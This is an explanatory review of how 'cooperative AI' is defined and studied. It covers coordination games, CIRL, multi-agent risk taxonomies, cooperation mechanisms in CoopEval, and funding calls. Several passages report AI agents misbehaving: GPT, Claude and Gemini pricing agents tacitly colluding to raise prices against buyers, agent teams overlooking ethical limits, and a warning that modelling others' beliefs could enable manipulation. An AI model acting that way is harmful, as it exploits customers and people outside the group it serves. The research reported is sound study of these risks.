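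Newer models can still misread one another. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports a game in which Gemini 3 Pro used the hint "1" to get GPT 5.2 to play a red 1. The hint also applied to a yellow 1, which was useless because another yellow 1 was already on the table. GPT 5.2 assumed that a cooperative partner would hint only at useful cards, so it played the yellow 1 and the team lost its only life. Each model's reasoning made sense under its own convention. A single game doesn't show how often this happens.

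The other standard test is Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and receive a joint reward for the dishes they deliver. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), agents generally scored lower with people than with other agents, which the researchers attribute to differences in the participants' experience of the game. *OvercookedV2* (2025) argues that the original has significant shortcomings as a test of coordination. Its new version limits what each cook can see, gives some information to only one of them and varies where they start. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes one of the new kitchens, where only one cook knows the recipe and the other has to infer it from the ingredients the first one carries.

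In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) criticise research on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked because almost all of the more than 700 papers they count change the partner but keep the kitchen. Agents trained in a single kitchen failed when they were tested in 100 new ones, so good results in the standard kitchens had been weak evidence of a general ability to work with strangers. Their own method trains an agent with many partners in many kitchens. In a trial with 73 people and two kitchens that the agent had never seen, it outscored agents trained with five other methods, and participants rated it as more adaptable.

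*Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* calls ad hoc teamwork a subfield of cooperative AI. The founding definition supports this, since unfamiliar partners often miss available gains. Both lines of research reward adaptability, but it can be a weakness in mixed-motive settings. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives the example of a Stravinsky lover whose partner is still learning. If the Stravinsky lover never goes to hear Bach, the partner is never rewarded for choosing Bach and learns to choose Stravinsky. The two then meet every time, so they would score perfectly on a test of coordination, even though the Stravinsky lover always gets a payoff of 2 and the partner only 1.

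### When only the human knows the goal

"Cooperative" has another meaning in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches somebody act and infers what they want. CIRL turns this into a game between a human and a robot with identical payoffs. The reward depends on the state of the world, on what both players do, and on a quantity, *θ*, which represents what the human wants and which only the human knows. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible values of *θ* and updates them as it watches the human act.

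Suppose a robot is fetching a cap for Bill, who is equally likely to want the red one or the blue one. Both get a reward of 1 if it brings the right cap and 0 if it doesn't. If the robot guesses, they expect 0.5 each. If Bill points to the cap he wants, which reduces the shared reward by 0.1, they get 0.9 each. Bill therefore has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although neither teaching nor learning is rewarded directly.

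In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger games of this kind and found such teaching. Their "human" was a computed strategy, so the result shows which behaviour would benefit a person rather than how people actually behave. They also showed how to drop the original assumption that the human acts perfectly rationally.

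CIRL assumes that the robot has the same goal as the human and lacks only information about what that goal is, so Malik and colleagues present it as a formal version of the alignment problem. For Dafoe and colleagues, it is therefore an edge case of cooperation, in which only the human's welfare is at stake.

They also count learning what others want among the skills that cooperation needs, and CIRL's methods could be useful for that. But the incentive to teach can disappear when interests conflict. A seller who would accept $50 for a snowboard gains by revealing this to her own agent. If she reveals it to the buyer's agent, it will probably offer her little more than $50, even if the buyer would have paid $80. An agent that learned about people only in CIRL games would have no reason to expect them to hide or exaggerate what they want.

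### Agents that divide a task

Software developers also say that language-model agents cooperate when several of them share a job. One agent might break a programming task into parts, assign them to other agents and combine the results. The developer writes the instructions for all the agents, and they work towards one user's goal.

Such teams can fail even when their members' interests don't conflict. The teams in Shen and colleagues' experiment overlooked ethical limits when they divided up their work, and the agents that Yadav and colleagues studied sometimes withheld help they could have given without any disadvantage to themselves. Adding specialists doesn't always improve the result either. Ramesh and colleagues found that, in some Hanabi settings, a single agent with detailed instructions did as well as a group of agents with specialised roles.

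Skill at one kind of teamwork can carry over to another. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small language model on ratings of Hanabi moves, then tested ten copies of it in a guessing game. Each copy names a number without seeing the others' guesses, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The copies learn only whether their total is too high or too low. In two sets of 200 games, the trained model won 73% and 71.5%, compared with 61% and 60.5% before training. Both games reward the whole team, so the improvement doesn't show how the model would treat a rival. Ramesh and colleagues also warn that skill at modelling other agents' beliefs could be used for manipulation.

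Under the founding definition, a team like this is at most an edge case. Its members have no separate principals and usually no welfare of their own, so it resembles the robot whose arm and leg run on different programs. If the lead agent can give orders, the team also has an authority that can settle disputes, which drivers and governments often lack. Dividing the work well is still an engineering problem, but solving it doesn't require anyone to bargain or keep a promise against their own interest.

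That changes when one member works for someone else. Suppose a team of agents planning a holiday brings in a booking agent that belongs to a hotel chain. The traveller and the chain both gain from a booking, but the chain gains more from an expensive one. If the planning agents share information with the booking agent as freely as they do with one another, they may tell it the most the traveller is willing to pay.

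## How do multi-agent safety researchers use the term now?

Current research programmes differ in whether "cooperative" describes an agent, a set of rules or a group of humans. For instance, the developers of the traveller's planning agents could train them to be more careful with the hotel chain's booking agent. The company that runs the booking platform could instead change the rules for dealings between the agents, perhaps by enforcing any deal they reach or by publishing how each agent has treated past customers. Researchers call both kinds of work cooperative AI. They also use the term for software that helps people agree, even when no AI system is a party to the agreement.

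### The individual and the planner

Dafoe and colleagues' 2020 distinction between an individual's perspective and a planner's allows for this variety. Researchers who take the individual perspective usually work on one party's ability to understand, communicate and make commitments, which would include advising Bill on how to win Rose's trust. Those who take the planner perspective usually work on policies, institutions and other things that everyone shares, such as an umpire appointed to enforce swaps of caps.

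The methods differ too. From the individual perspective, an agent looks for its best action given how others will respond. A planner for a large population tries to work out where everyone's behaviour will settle and what might improve it, a task Dafoe and colleagues compare to a problem in statistical physics.

Dafoe and colleagues point out that a planner may do most good by making individuals more competent rather than by improving the rules, and that an individual may do best by founding an institution rather than by improving their own skills. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also makes the second point, and adds that a player may want to know how to exploit an opponent as well as how to win the opponent's cooperation. Research that helped Bill to get both caps, for example, would serve an individual in a cooperation problem without helping anyone to cooperate.

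### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation's first technical report, provides the most widely used classification in the area. It sorts the ways groups of AI agents can fail by the goals the agents have and whether anybody wants them to cooperate.

| Failure | The agents' goals | Is cooperation wanted? | Example |
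|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same, or nearly | Yes | Two cars pull over to opposite sides for an ambulance and block it |
| Conflict | Different but overlapping | Yes | Fishing agents empty a shared lake |
| Collusion | Usually different but overlapping, sometimes the same | No | Pricing programs keep prices high |

Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment on the first row. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early language model, on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Another model described traffic scenes to both. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models on conflicting rules, the results don't show how often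 such failures would happen on real roads. They do show that two agents can fail together even when they share a goal and each follows a sensible rule.

To illustrate conflict, Hammond and colleagues cite a test called GovSim, in which groups of language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limited capacity to absorb pollution. In the 2024 results, even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

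"Conflict" here has an unusually broad meaning, covering any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that leaves a Pareto improvement unused. Bill and Rose are therefore in conflict when both keep their caps, even though they haven't quarrelled. If Bill gets both caps, they are not in conflict, because any change that helped Rose would make Bill worse off. By this definition, an agent that takes everything from a trusting partner hasn't caused a failure of cooperation.

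The line between miscoordination and conflict is also blurred in places. Hammond and colleagues say that miscoordination strictly requires identical preferences, but then allow it where interests are merely close. Two hunters who settle for hares would both prefer to catch a stag together, but if only one hunts the stag, each would rather be the one hunting hares. Their case could be classed as either miscoordination or conflict.

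The headings lead to different forecasts. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating, because among agents that share a goal, one can announce a plan and the others can follow it. Greater ability may make conflict and collusion worse, because those problems come from what the agents are trying to do.

Seven risk factors can contribute to these failures, largely regardless of the agents' exact goals:

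| Risk factor | How it does harm |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things and may have reasons to hide them |
| Network effects | A small change in some agents or their connections alters the whole group's behaviour |
| Selection pressures | Training, or users' choice of agents, favours undesirable behaviour |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and set off feedback loops |
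| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, so they miss mutual gains |
| Emergent agency | Harmless systems acquire new abilities or goals in combination |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new means of attack and new weaknesses |

A seller's agent that hides its lowest price is an example of the first factor. The factors can overlap, as in the flash crash of 2010, which combined network effects with destabilising dynamics. Hammond and colleagues don't claim that the list is complete.

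### The whole subject or one remedy?

Hammond and colleagues describe cooperative AI as an "emerging subfield" that mainly studies how to engineer AI systems to help solve cooperation problems. They say their own subject is closely related but differs in two ways. It also covers unwanted cooperation, and it focuses on how failures arise rather than on the capabilities that would prevent them. The first difference is smaller than it sounds, because Dafoe and colleagues had included exclusion and collusion among the possible downsides of cooperative AI.

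The word "cooperative" also appears in a list of six research directions for preventing conflict. One is to give agents "cooperative dispositions", so here the word describes the agent. An agent might care more about future rewards or dislike unequal outcomes, or its developers might edit the training data to make it less vengeful. The other five directions are incentives that agents offer one another, ways of establishing trust, principles for choosing among several equilibria, legal and institutional controls on agents, and a style of reasoning suited to agents that resemble each other.

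Under the founding definition, most of the other five would also count as cooperative AI, since they are ways of helping agents find joint gains. Cooperative AI would then cover nearly all the work on miscoordination and conflict, but it would fit collusion badly, because colluding agents cooperate at other people's expense. Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson worked on both the 2020 paper and the 2025 report, so the authorship doesn't settle which reading is right.

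Hammond and colleagues also caution against relying on dispositions, because an intervention that requires changing the agents' goals is unlikely to help if self-interested companies develop the agents independently. A company can make its own agent more generous, but it has no say in how other companies build the agents that its own will meet.

### Driver training and traffic lights

Even when no one controls all the agents, someone may control the environment in which they interact. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) define agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols, outside the agents themselves, that shape how agents interact with the world. In their road safety analogy, training an agent to behave well is like training a driver, while infrastructure is like traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras.

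Chan and colleagues say agent infrastructure has three functions. It can attribute an agent's actions to a person or company, as a number plate does for a car. It can shape interactions, for instance by providing a common language for agents or a mechanism that enforces their commitments. And it can deal with harm afterwards by letting people report incidents or undo what an agent did.

Chan and colleagues compare research on "cooperation" to driver training, along with work on following instructions and resisting attacks. Yet they say that communication protocols and commitment devices matter most for avoiding cooperation problems between agents. They thus treat "cooperation" as something one builds into an agent, even though one can solve a "cooperation problem" from outside it. Dafoe and colleagues had counted institutions among the four things cooperation needs, so their 2020 definition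 of cooperative AI could include a commitment device that Chan and colleagues would call infrastructure.

Companies have already published some of the protocols. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) lists several, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, which connects agents to one another. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes the Google protocol as a step towards "a network of cooperating agents". Cooperating here means finding another agent, negotiating permissions, exchanging messages and managing long tasks together. That could be enough for two hunters, who only need to tell each other they will hunt the stag, but it wouldn't solve Bill and Rose's problem, because nothing on the list makes a promise binding.

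Infrastructure such as a common language is useful to an agent only if its partners use it too, so its value depends largely on how many people adopt it. Chan and colleagues add that commitment devices will be most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Chan and colleagues describe what infrastructure could do, but not which kind makes agents cooperate most. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by changing the rules while keeping the games and language models the same. They presented the work at ICML, a large machine learning conference, and call it the first comparative study of cooperation mechanisms.

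In a September 2026 post, *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde defines a cooperation mechanism as infrastructure that makes mutually beneficial outcomes stable without rewriting the agents' preferences. Tewolde also requires that players remain free to act as they would have in the original game, and that the mechanism not create any extra payoff. Paying Bill and Rose out of a charity's budget to swap caps would break the second condition.

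Four kinds of mechanism meet the conditions:

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again and remember what happened.
- **Reputation:** Players meet new partners each round but can see the partners' records.
- **Mediation:** Players may let a third party choose for them, and they know its plan in advance.
- **Contracts:** Players agree on payments to one another that depend on what each does.

As calculated earlier, repetition can keep Bill and Rose cooperating. Reputation works in a similar way, except that a stranger does the punishing. This makes records harder to interpret, because if Rose defected in her last round, she may have been cheating or punishing a cheat. A stranger could only tell which by checking her last partner's record.

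A mediator could announce that it will hand over both caps if Bill and Rose both delegate to it, but won't hand over the cap of a player who delegates alone. If Bill delegates, Rose gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting for herself. If Bill acts for himself, Rose does as well by delegating as by keeping her cap. So neither player can do worse by delegating than by acting alone.

A suitable contract could require a player who keeps their cap to pay the other player 3 points. If Rose hands over her cap, Bill gets 3 points by handing his over but only 5 − 3 = 2 by keeping it. If Rose keeps hers, Bill gets 0 + 3 = 3 by handing his over but only 1 by keeping it, because the two payments cancel out. Handing over the cap is therefore the dominant strategy, as it would be with any payment above 2 points. Such a contract works only if players can transfer payoffs to each other, which Tewolde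 and colleagues note is often impossible, for example when a player is emotionally attached to an item.

The paper's main theorem puts the mechanisms on a common footing. Take any game in which the players choose once and simultaneously, and let *s** be one of its Nash equilibria. Suppose some other combination of actions, *a*, is better for everybody:

*u*ᵢ(*a*) > *u*ᵢ(*s**) for every player *i*,

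where *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff. Then mediation and contracts can each support the payoffs of *a* in a subgame perfect equilibrium, which is an equilibrium in which no player relies on a threat they wouldn't carry out. Repetition can do so too if another round is likely enough, and so can reputation if players can also look up the records of a partner's past partners. For reputation without those further records, Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker version that guarantees only a Nash equilibrium.

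In each proof, everyone plays *a* until somebody departs from it, and then everyone plays *s\**. Bill and Rose keep their caps under *s\** and swap them under *a*. The theorem doesn't justify giving Bill both caps, because Rose would then do worse than in the equilibrium *s\**.

It also doesn't guarantee that players will reach the better outcome, because everyone defecting and turning down any contract is still an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models reach the better equilibrium.

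### What the language models did

Tewolde and colleagues used four social dilemmas: a prisoner's dilemma, a small version of the traveller's dilemma with prices from $2 to $5, a public goods game and a trust game. In the public goods game, each of three players can give up 1 point so that all three, including themselves, get half a point each. In the trust game, the first player decides whether to invest and the second decides whether to share the returns. The second player always does better by not sharing, so a first player who foresees this won't invest. They added a stag hunt as a fifth game and reported it separately because its difficulty is coordination.

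The researchers tested six models from 2024 and 2025, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning as two. The others were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, GPT-4o and a small version of Qwen3. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and had the models play one another three times in every possible line-up. Under repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, and models saw the last three rounds. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a mediator or a contract, then the models voted on which proposal to use. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

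To compare games with different payoffs, the researchers rescaled the results so that 0 is what players get when everyone defects and 1 is what they get when everyone cooperates. The table gives the averages for the four social dilemmas.

| Mechanism | Equal shares of each model | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, including partners' past partners | 0.227 | Not calculated |
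| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned step by step. This differs slightly from earlier studies, which found that reasoning models cooperate less than others. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, though less often in the public goods game. The newer models' defection is only weak evidence of how generous they are in general, because the researchers had told them to pursue their own points, and defecting is the best way to do that. Claude Fable 5.1, a later model from the same family as Sonnet, gave credits away freely in Perrault and Wilder's experiment.

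The success of contracts and mediation is more informative, because the models cooperated even though they were still instructed to be selfish. The reasons they most often gave in writing for their decisions were maximising their own payoff and finding an equilibrium, so in that sense "cooperative" describes the rules rather than the agents.

Even so, the order of the top three warrants caution. The paper gives margins of ±0.141 for repetition, ±0.082 for mediation and ±0.037 for contracts. The range for mediation overlaps with each of the other two, but those for repetition and contracts don't overlap. Contracts and mediation also have an advantage because the experiment enforces the payments and faithfully carries out the mediator's plan. Repetition needs no such enforcement, which is why Tewolde and colleagues find its result after selection especially impressive.

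The average for contracts also doesn't show which models gained. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have received from mutual cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.557. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Payments can shift points between players as well as remove the temptation to defect.

### Why reputation did badly

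Reputation has the same kind of theoretical backing as the other mechanisms, but it recovered less than a third of the possible gain. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. When a partner had defected, they defected in return 80% to 100% of the time. Doubt about other players' intentions appeared in 58% of their explanations, far more than under any other mechanism.

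Results were worse when the models saw more of the past, although in theory a longer history should help players distinguish someone who cheated from someone who was punishing a cheat. Tewolde suggests that current models may find it hard to use long histories to make a decision, whereas a contract states explicitly how the incentives have changed. The researchers also found that reputation worked better when further rounds were less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts. This makes it doubtful that the models were responding to their reputations as rational players would.

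The stag hunt results hint at the opposite problem, that a contract may be too complex for a weak model when the players only need to trust each other. GPT-4o and Qwen3 still failed to hunt stag reliably under contracts, but succeeded under every other mechanism.

### Selection among models

The right-hand column of the table shows what would happen if users switched to whichever model earns more. Each model begins with an equal share of the population. Over 1,000 steps, a model's share grows if it earns more than average and shrinks if it earns less.

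Without a mechanism, this process drives out GPT-4o, the only model that cooperates much, and the average falls towards 0. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the average rises almost to 1, because models that cooperate well do better than those that don't. A model's success can depend heavily on which other models it plays with. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3 had the second-best score when all models had equal shares, but the second-worst at the end.

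The models don't learn during this process, though. It changes only how common each one is, so a near-perfect score partly means that the models that handled the mechanism badly have almost disappeared. The process also can't produce a new agent designed to exploit the rules, and Tewolde and colleagues leave tests with such agents for later research.

They also stress that they compared particular versions of the mechanisms. A different voting procedure might have weakened contracts, and an agreed norm for judging records might have strengthened reputation. Tewolde calls the ranking a starting point. He proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each mechanism, listing the infrastructure it needs, what it guarantees in theory, how it performed and which safety failures testers observed. A mechanism that produces plenty of cooperation could score well and still be unacceptable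 if it helped the participants collude against someone else.

### Playing against a copy

Theorists have also asked whether AI agents could cooperate in ways that people can't. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) propose a game theory of highly advanced AI agents, focused on achieving cooperation. They argue that such agents differ in some ways from the players game theorists usually study, and that these differences create new difficulties and opportunities. In a talk with the same title, Conitzer says he is especially interested in how the differences might help avoid "tragedies of algorithmic interaction".

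One difference is that an AI agent may meet a near-copy of itself. Suppose Bill's and Rose's assistants run on the same model, and each assigns probability *p* to the other making the same choice. An assistant that treats its own choice as evidence about the other's expects 3*p* from cooperating and *p* + 5(1 − *p*) from defecting, so cooperating looks better if *p* is above 5/7 (about 71%). Hammond and colleagues include this approach, called evidential reasoning, among their six research directions for addressing conflict.

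Many people reject the argument because defecting brings more points whatever the copy has decided. Even agents that accept it need a sound estimate of *p*. In follow-up experiments that Tewolde describes, models generally cooperated more when told that a partner was more similar to them. But it made little difference whether the similarity score came from a meaningful test or was arbitrary, and an agent that cooperates because of an arbitrary score is easy to fool. The models also tended to overestimate how much they resembled others.

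In this usage, "cooperative AI" is a branch of theory about agents with unusual properties. It overlaps with work on mechanisms, because someone has to provide trustworthy information about how similar agents are. But its results could also lead developers to change how an agent reasons.

### Helping people agree

The remaining use of the term covers AI that helps humans cooperate without being a player in the game itself. The Cooperative AI Foundation argues in *AI for Human Cooperation*, a unit of its course for newcomers, that many of humanity's greatest challenges are cooperation problems, so AI that is good at solving them could be invaluable. Dafoe and colleagues likewise wrote that conversations about cooperative AI "ought to" include tools for human cooperation. They hoped that people who build such tools and people who study the science of cooperation would learn from each other.

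The course's examples include *The AI Economist*, an experiment that takes the planner perspective literally. One program learns to set taxes in a simulated economy while the programs that work in it learn how to respond. The planner can't simply find the best tax for their current behavior, because they will behave differently once the tax changes. The experiment takes the aim of the taxes as given, however, and the course identifies agreement on such aims as a central difficulty for human societies.

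Tools for public deliberation deal with that difficulty more directly. Polis, which Taiwan has used to involve citizens in lawmaking, collects and maps the opinions of large groups without letting participants reply to one another's comments. The Habermas Machine, developed by a team at Google DeepMind, writes new proposals meant to win wide agreement and leave a group less divided.

Residents who disagree about a new road might all prefer some compromise that none of them has thought of. A machine that finds this compromise solves a cooperation problem in the founding sense, much like the translation program that helps two traders strike a deal. But agreement isn't always a joint gain, so counting signatures isn't enough to identify one. Residents might all endorse a statement so vague that it changes nothing, or accept a compromise that leaves some of them worse off than they are with the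 existing road.

This work is a marginal case for researchers who study risks from interacting AI agents. A deliberation tool may involve only one AI system, which has no co-player and no principal with a stake in the outcome. Hammond and colleagues set aside risks that would arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, and say they almost entirely neglect benefits such as help with cooperating. A biased Habermas Machine would be a serious problem, but it would fall outside their report's scope.

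The separation may not last. Dafoe and colleagues mention early studies in which an artificial agent's presence substantially changed how a human group behaved, so a tool that joins a discussion can become something like a participant. If citizens sent AI representatives to deliberate for them, the meeting would involve several agents with several principals, and both groups of researchers would have reason to study it.

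### Rival labels

"Multi-agent safety" and "multi-agent risks" have become the usual names for research on harm from interacting agents. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of risks from AI, lists the same failures and risk factors as Hammond and colleagues in its multi-agent category. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) uses "multi-agent risks" for hazards that emerge from interaction, including some that are absent when agents work alone. These labels name a danger rather than the aspiration named by "cooperative AI". They also apply easily to collusion and to a harmful team whose members all serve one principal.

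The term "multi-agent security" suggests an attacker, and Hammond and colleagues use it in roughly that sense, for threats such as coordinated attacks by many agents and security failures that spread from one agent to the next. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security uses the term much more broadly. It invites work on upgrading a "cooperation infrastructure" of norms, laws, rights and institutions, and on making the deployment of cooperative AI less risky. Chan and colleagues use "infrastructure" differently, to mean technical systems and protocols.

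A newer label, "distributional AGI safety", comes from a Google DeepMind paper. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the paper considers what follows if such abilities emerge from coordinated networks of more limited systems rather than in one powerful agent. The power that people have to control would then come from smooth cooperation among the agents, whereas under the label "cooperative AI", better cooperation among agents usually counts as progress.

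### What funders ask for

Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British government research agency, announced a joint call for research on 11 June 2026, with support from Google.org. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) describes funding of up to $10 million for research on how large systems of agents behave as a group. It uses the word "cooperative" only in the foundation's name.

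The announcement lists four priorities: realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, agent infrastructure, and methods of oversight and control. Under infrastructure, it calls for stress tests of protocols for identity, reputation and commitment. These protocols are close to what Tewolde calls cooperation infrastructure, and reputation is one of the mechanisms that CoopEval compares. The same work can therefore fit both a call for safety research and a programme on cooperation.

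The Cooperative AI Foundation's own version of the call, *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, keeps a little more of the older vocabulary. As background, it says that interactions among agents with different principals create new opportunities for cooperation and shared benefit, as well as new risks. The funding is for research to understand, evaluate and control those risks.

The four priorities in the original announcement don't include help for human groups. But Granted AI, a grants website, lists AI for facilitating human cooperation as a priority of the fund, which makes the call seem broader than the funders described. The Cooperative AI Foundation hasn't dropped the subject, since its blog reported on a workshop about AI for democracy in August 2026, two months after the call opened.

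Grants range from funding for small exploratory projects to awards of $1 million. Applicants also have to show that companies are unlikely to solve the problem without the grant because of a failure of markets, coordination or incentives. A safety protocol that would benefit all AI companies, but that none wants to pay for alone, would qualify.

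## Whose welfare must cooperation serve?

The contracts that got language models to cooperate in CoopEval would work equally well for a cartel. Suppose two sellers agree to keep their prices high. Each gains 3 points, while their customers lose 8 in total. If "joint welfare" covers only the sellers, it rises by 6 and they have solved a cooperation problem. But it falls by 2 once the customers are included, which means the sellers have done harm.

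Dafoe and colleagues call the problem of cooperation well defined for any given set of agents, but they give no rule for choosing the set. They acknowledge that agents that work well together may still harm others, and list exclusion, collusion and coercion among the possible downsides of cooperative AI. Exclusion harms people outside the cooperating group. Reputation systems on the dark web, for example, help criminals trust one another, and a country that becomes more united may pose a greater risk to its rivals. Collusion undermines competition that benefits others, as when students share answers in an exam or firms fix prices.

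### Prices that nobody agreed on

Sellers who want high prices face much the same problem as Bill and Rose, because each gains by undercutting the others but all lose if everyone does. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether software could overcome this problem without an agreement. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, they had two GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms.

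Each run lasted 300 periods. Before setting a price, each agent received both firms' past prices, its own firm's sales and profits, and notes it had written earlier. The agents couldn't exchange messages and weren't told that their competitor was a program. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that they should avoid competing.

With costs of 1 per unit, the competitive price in this market, at which neither firm can gain in a single period by changing its price alone, is about 1.47. The firms' combined profit would be highest at about 1.93. Fish and colleagues did 21 runs with each of two prompts, and both led to prices above the competitive level. In one prompt, they told the agents not to undermine profitability, and the firms' profits came close to those of a monopoly. In the other, they noted that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, which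 led to lower prices and profits than the first prompt.

The agents' attempts to avoid a price war help to explain the result. When Fish and colleagues returned to early points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices. An August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results hold for GPT-5.2 as well as GPT-4.

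Each agent served its own firm, and together they secured a gain at the expense of the firms' customers. Neither agent disobeyed its principal or conspired with the other.

In the latest follow-up, *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in the same kind of market and varied which models ran them. Lee used the cheapest versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek, with as little step-by-step reasoning as each allowed. Each market had four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of each of the four. Lee ran each of the 11 possible combinations 20 times, for 200 periods per run.

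Collusion should be harder with four sellers. If all four charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.20 per period, but a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34 and leaves each of the others with 0.08. Even so, four Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available from collusion and four Gemini agents captured 72%. DeepSeek agents captured 24%. GPT agents captured none, but this was not due to competition. Their prices drifted above the monopoly level, where sales fall so far that sellers lose as well. Buyers can therefore face very high prices even when sellers fail to collude.

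Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that AI sellers colluded less when they differed in certain ways. Two patient agents priced 22% above the competitive level. That figure fell to 10% when one agent was short-sighted, and to 7% when one had less data on past prices. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference. Lee found no significant difference between mixed and single-model markets overall, although markets with one seller of each model were less collusive than the average single-model market.

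In Lee's mixed markets, the Gemini agents tended to lead prices up, but the DeepSeek agents earned the most and the Claude agents came second, ahead of Gemini. Gemini's rivals charged a few cents less, and once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new price cut only about one time in five. A regulator who blamed the seller that raised the price would therefore miss the sellers that profited most from the increase.

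In both Lee's experiment and the original, a formula stands in for the buyers, who have no strategy and no payoff of their own. One can still estimate what they lose. For this type of demand, the standard measure of what buyers gain from the market is

*μ* ln(1 + Σ e^((*a* − *p*ᵢ)/*μ*)), summed over the sellers,

where *p*ᵢ is seller *i*'s price. In Lee's market, *a* is 2 and stands for the quality of the products, and *μ* is 0.25 and describes how much they differ from one another. At Lee's two benchmark prices, the formula gives these results:

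| | Competitive price (1.33) | Monopoly price (2.05) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of the four sellers | 0.33 | 0.80 | +0.48 |
| Buyers' gain from the market | 1.02 | 0.36 | −0.66 |
| Total | 1.35 | 1.16 | −0.18 |

A perfect cartel would thus do more harm than good, in nearly the same proportions as the two sellers in the opening example.

### Eight and three, or five and five?

Both totals, −0.18 and −2, depend on the assumption that a point means the same to a buyer as to a seller. If a buyer's point counted for less than three quarters of a seller's, the total would be positive for the cartel that gained 6 while its customers lost 8. One therefore has to decide both who counts and how to combine their welfare.

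Suppose Bill and Rose can choose between two agreements. The first gives Bill 8 and Rose 3, and the second gives them 5 each. If they can't agree, each gets a fallback of 2. Both agreements are Pareto improvements on the fallback, but neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, so the Pareto criterion doesn't help them choose between the two.

Adding up the payoffs favours (8, 3), by 11 to 10. Another rule multiplies the parties' gains over the fallback. The gains are 6 and 1 under the first agreement and 3 and 3 under the second, so this rule favours (5, 5), by 9 to 6. A third rule compares only the lower payoff in each agreement, and it also favours (5, 5), by 5 to 3.

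Economists call a rule of this kind a welfare function. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists these three among four that are commonly discussed. The product rule comes from John Nash's work on bargaining. The fourth rule, by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, divides the gains in proportion to the most each party could have hoped for, which is 6 for Bill and 3 for Rose.

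If Bill and Rose may also draw lots between the two agreements, the four rules give four different answers:

| Rule | Chance of (8, 3) | Bill expects | Rose expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 100% | 8 | 3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 43% | 6.29 | 4.14 |
| Highest product of gains | 25% | 5.75 | 4.50 |
| Best for the worse-off party | 0% | 5 | 5 |

None of the rules favours Bill or Rose as a person, since each would give the same result if the two swapped places. Any of these rules could reasonably define "joint welfare".

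### Comparing one person's gain with another's

As with the measure of individual alignment, multiplying all of one party's payoffs by the same positive number leaves that party's preferences unchanged. Suppose Rose's payoffs are four times as large. The fallback becomes (2, 8), and the agreements become (8, 12) and (5, 20). The second agreement now has the larger sum, 25 against 20. The worse-off party gets 8 under the first agreement and 5 under the second, so the third rule now selects the first. Both rankings have reversed, although the agreements and both parties' preferences are the same as before.

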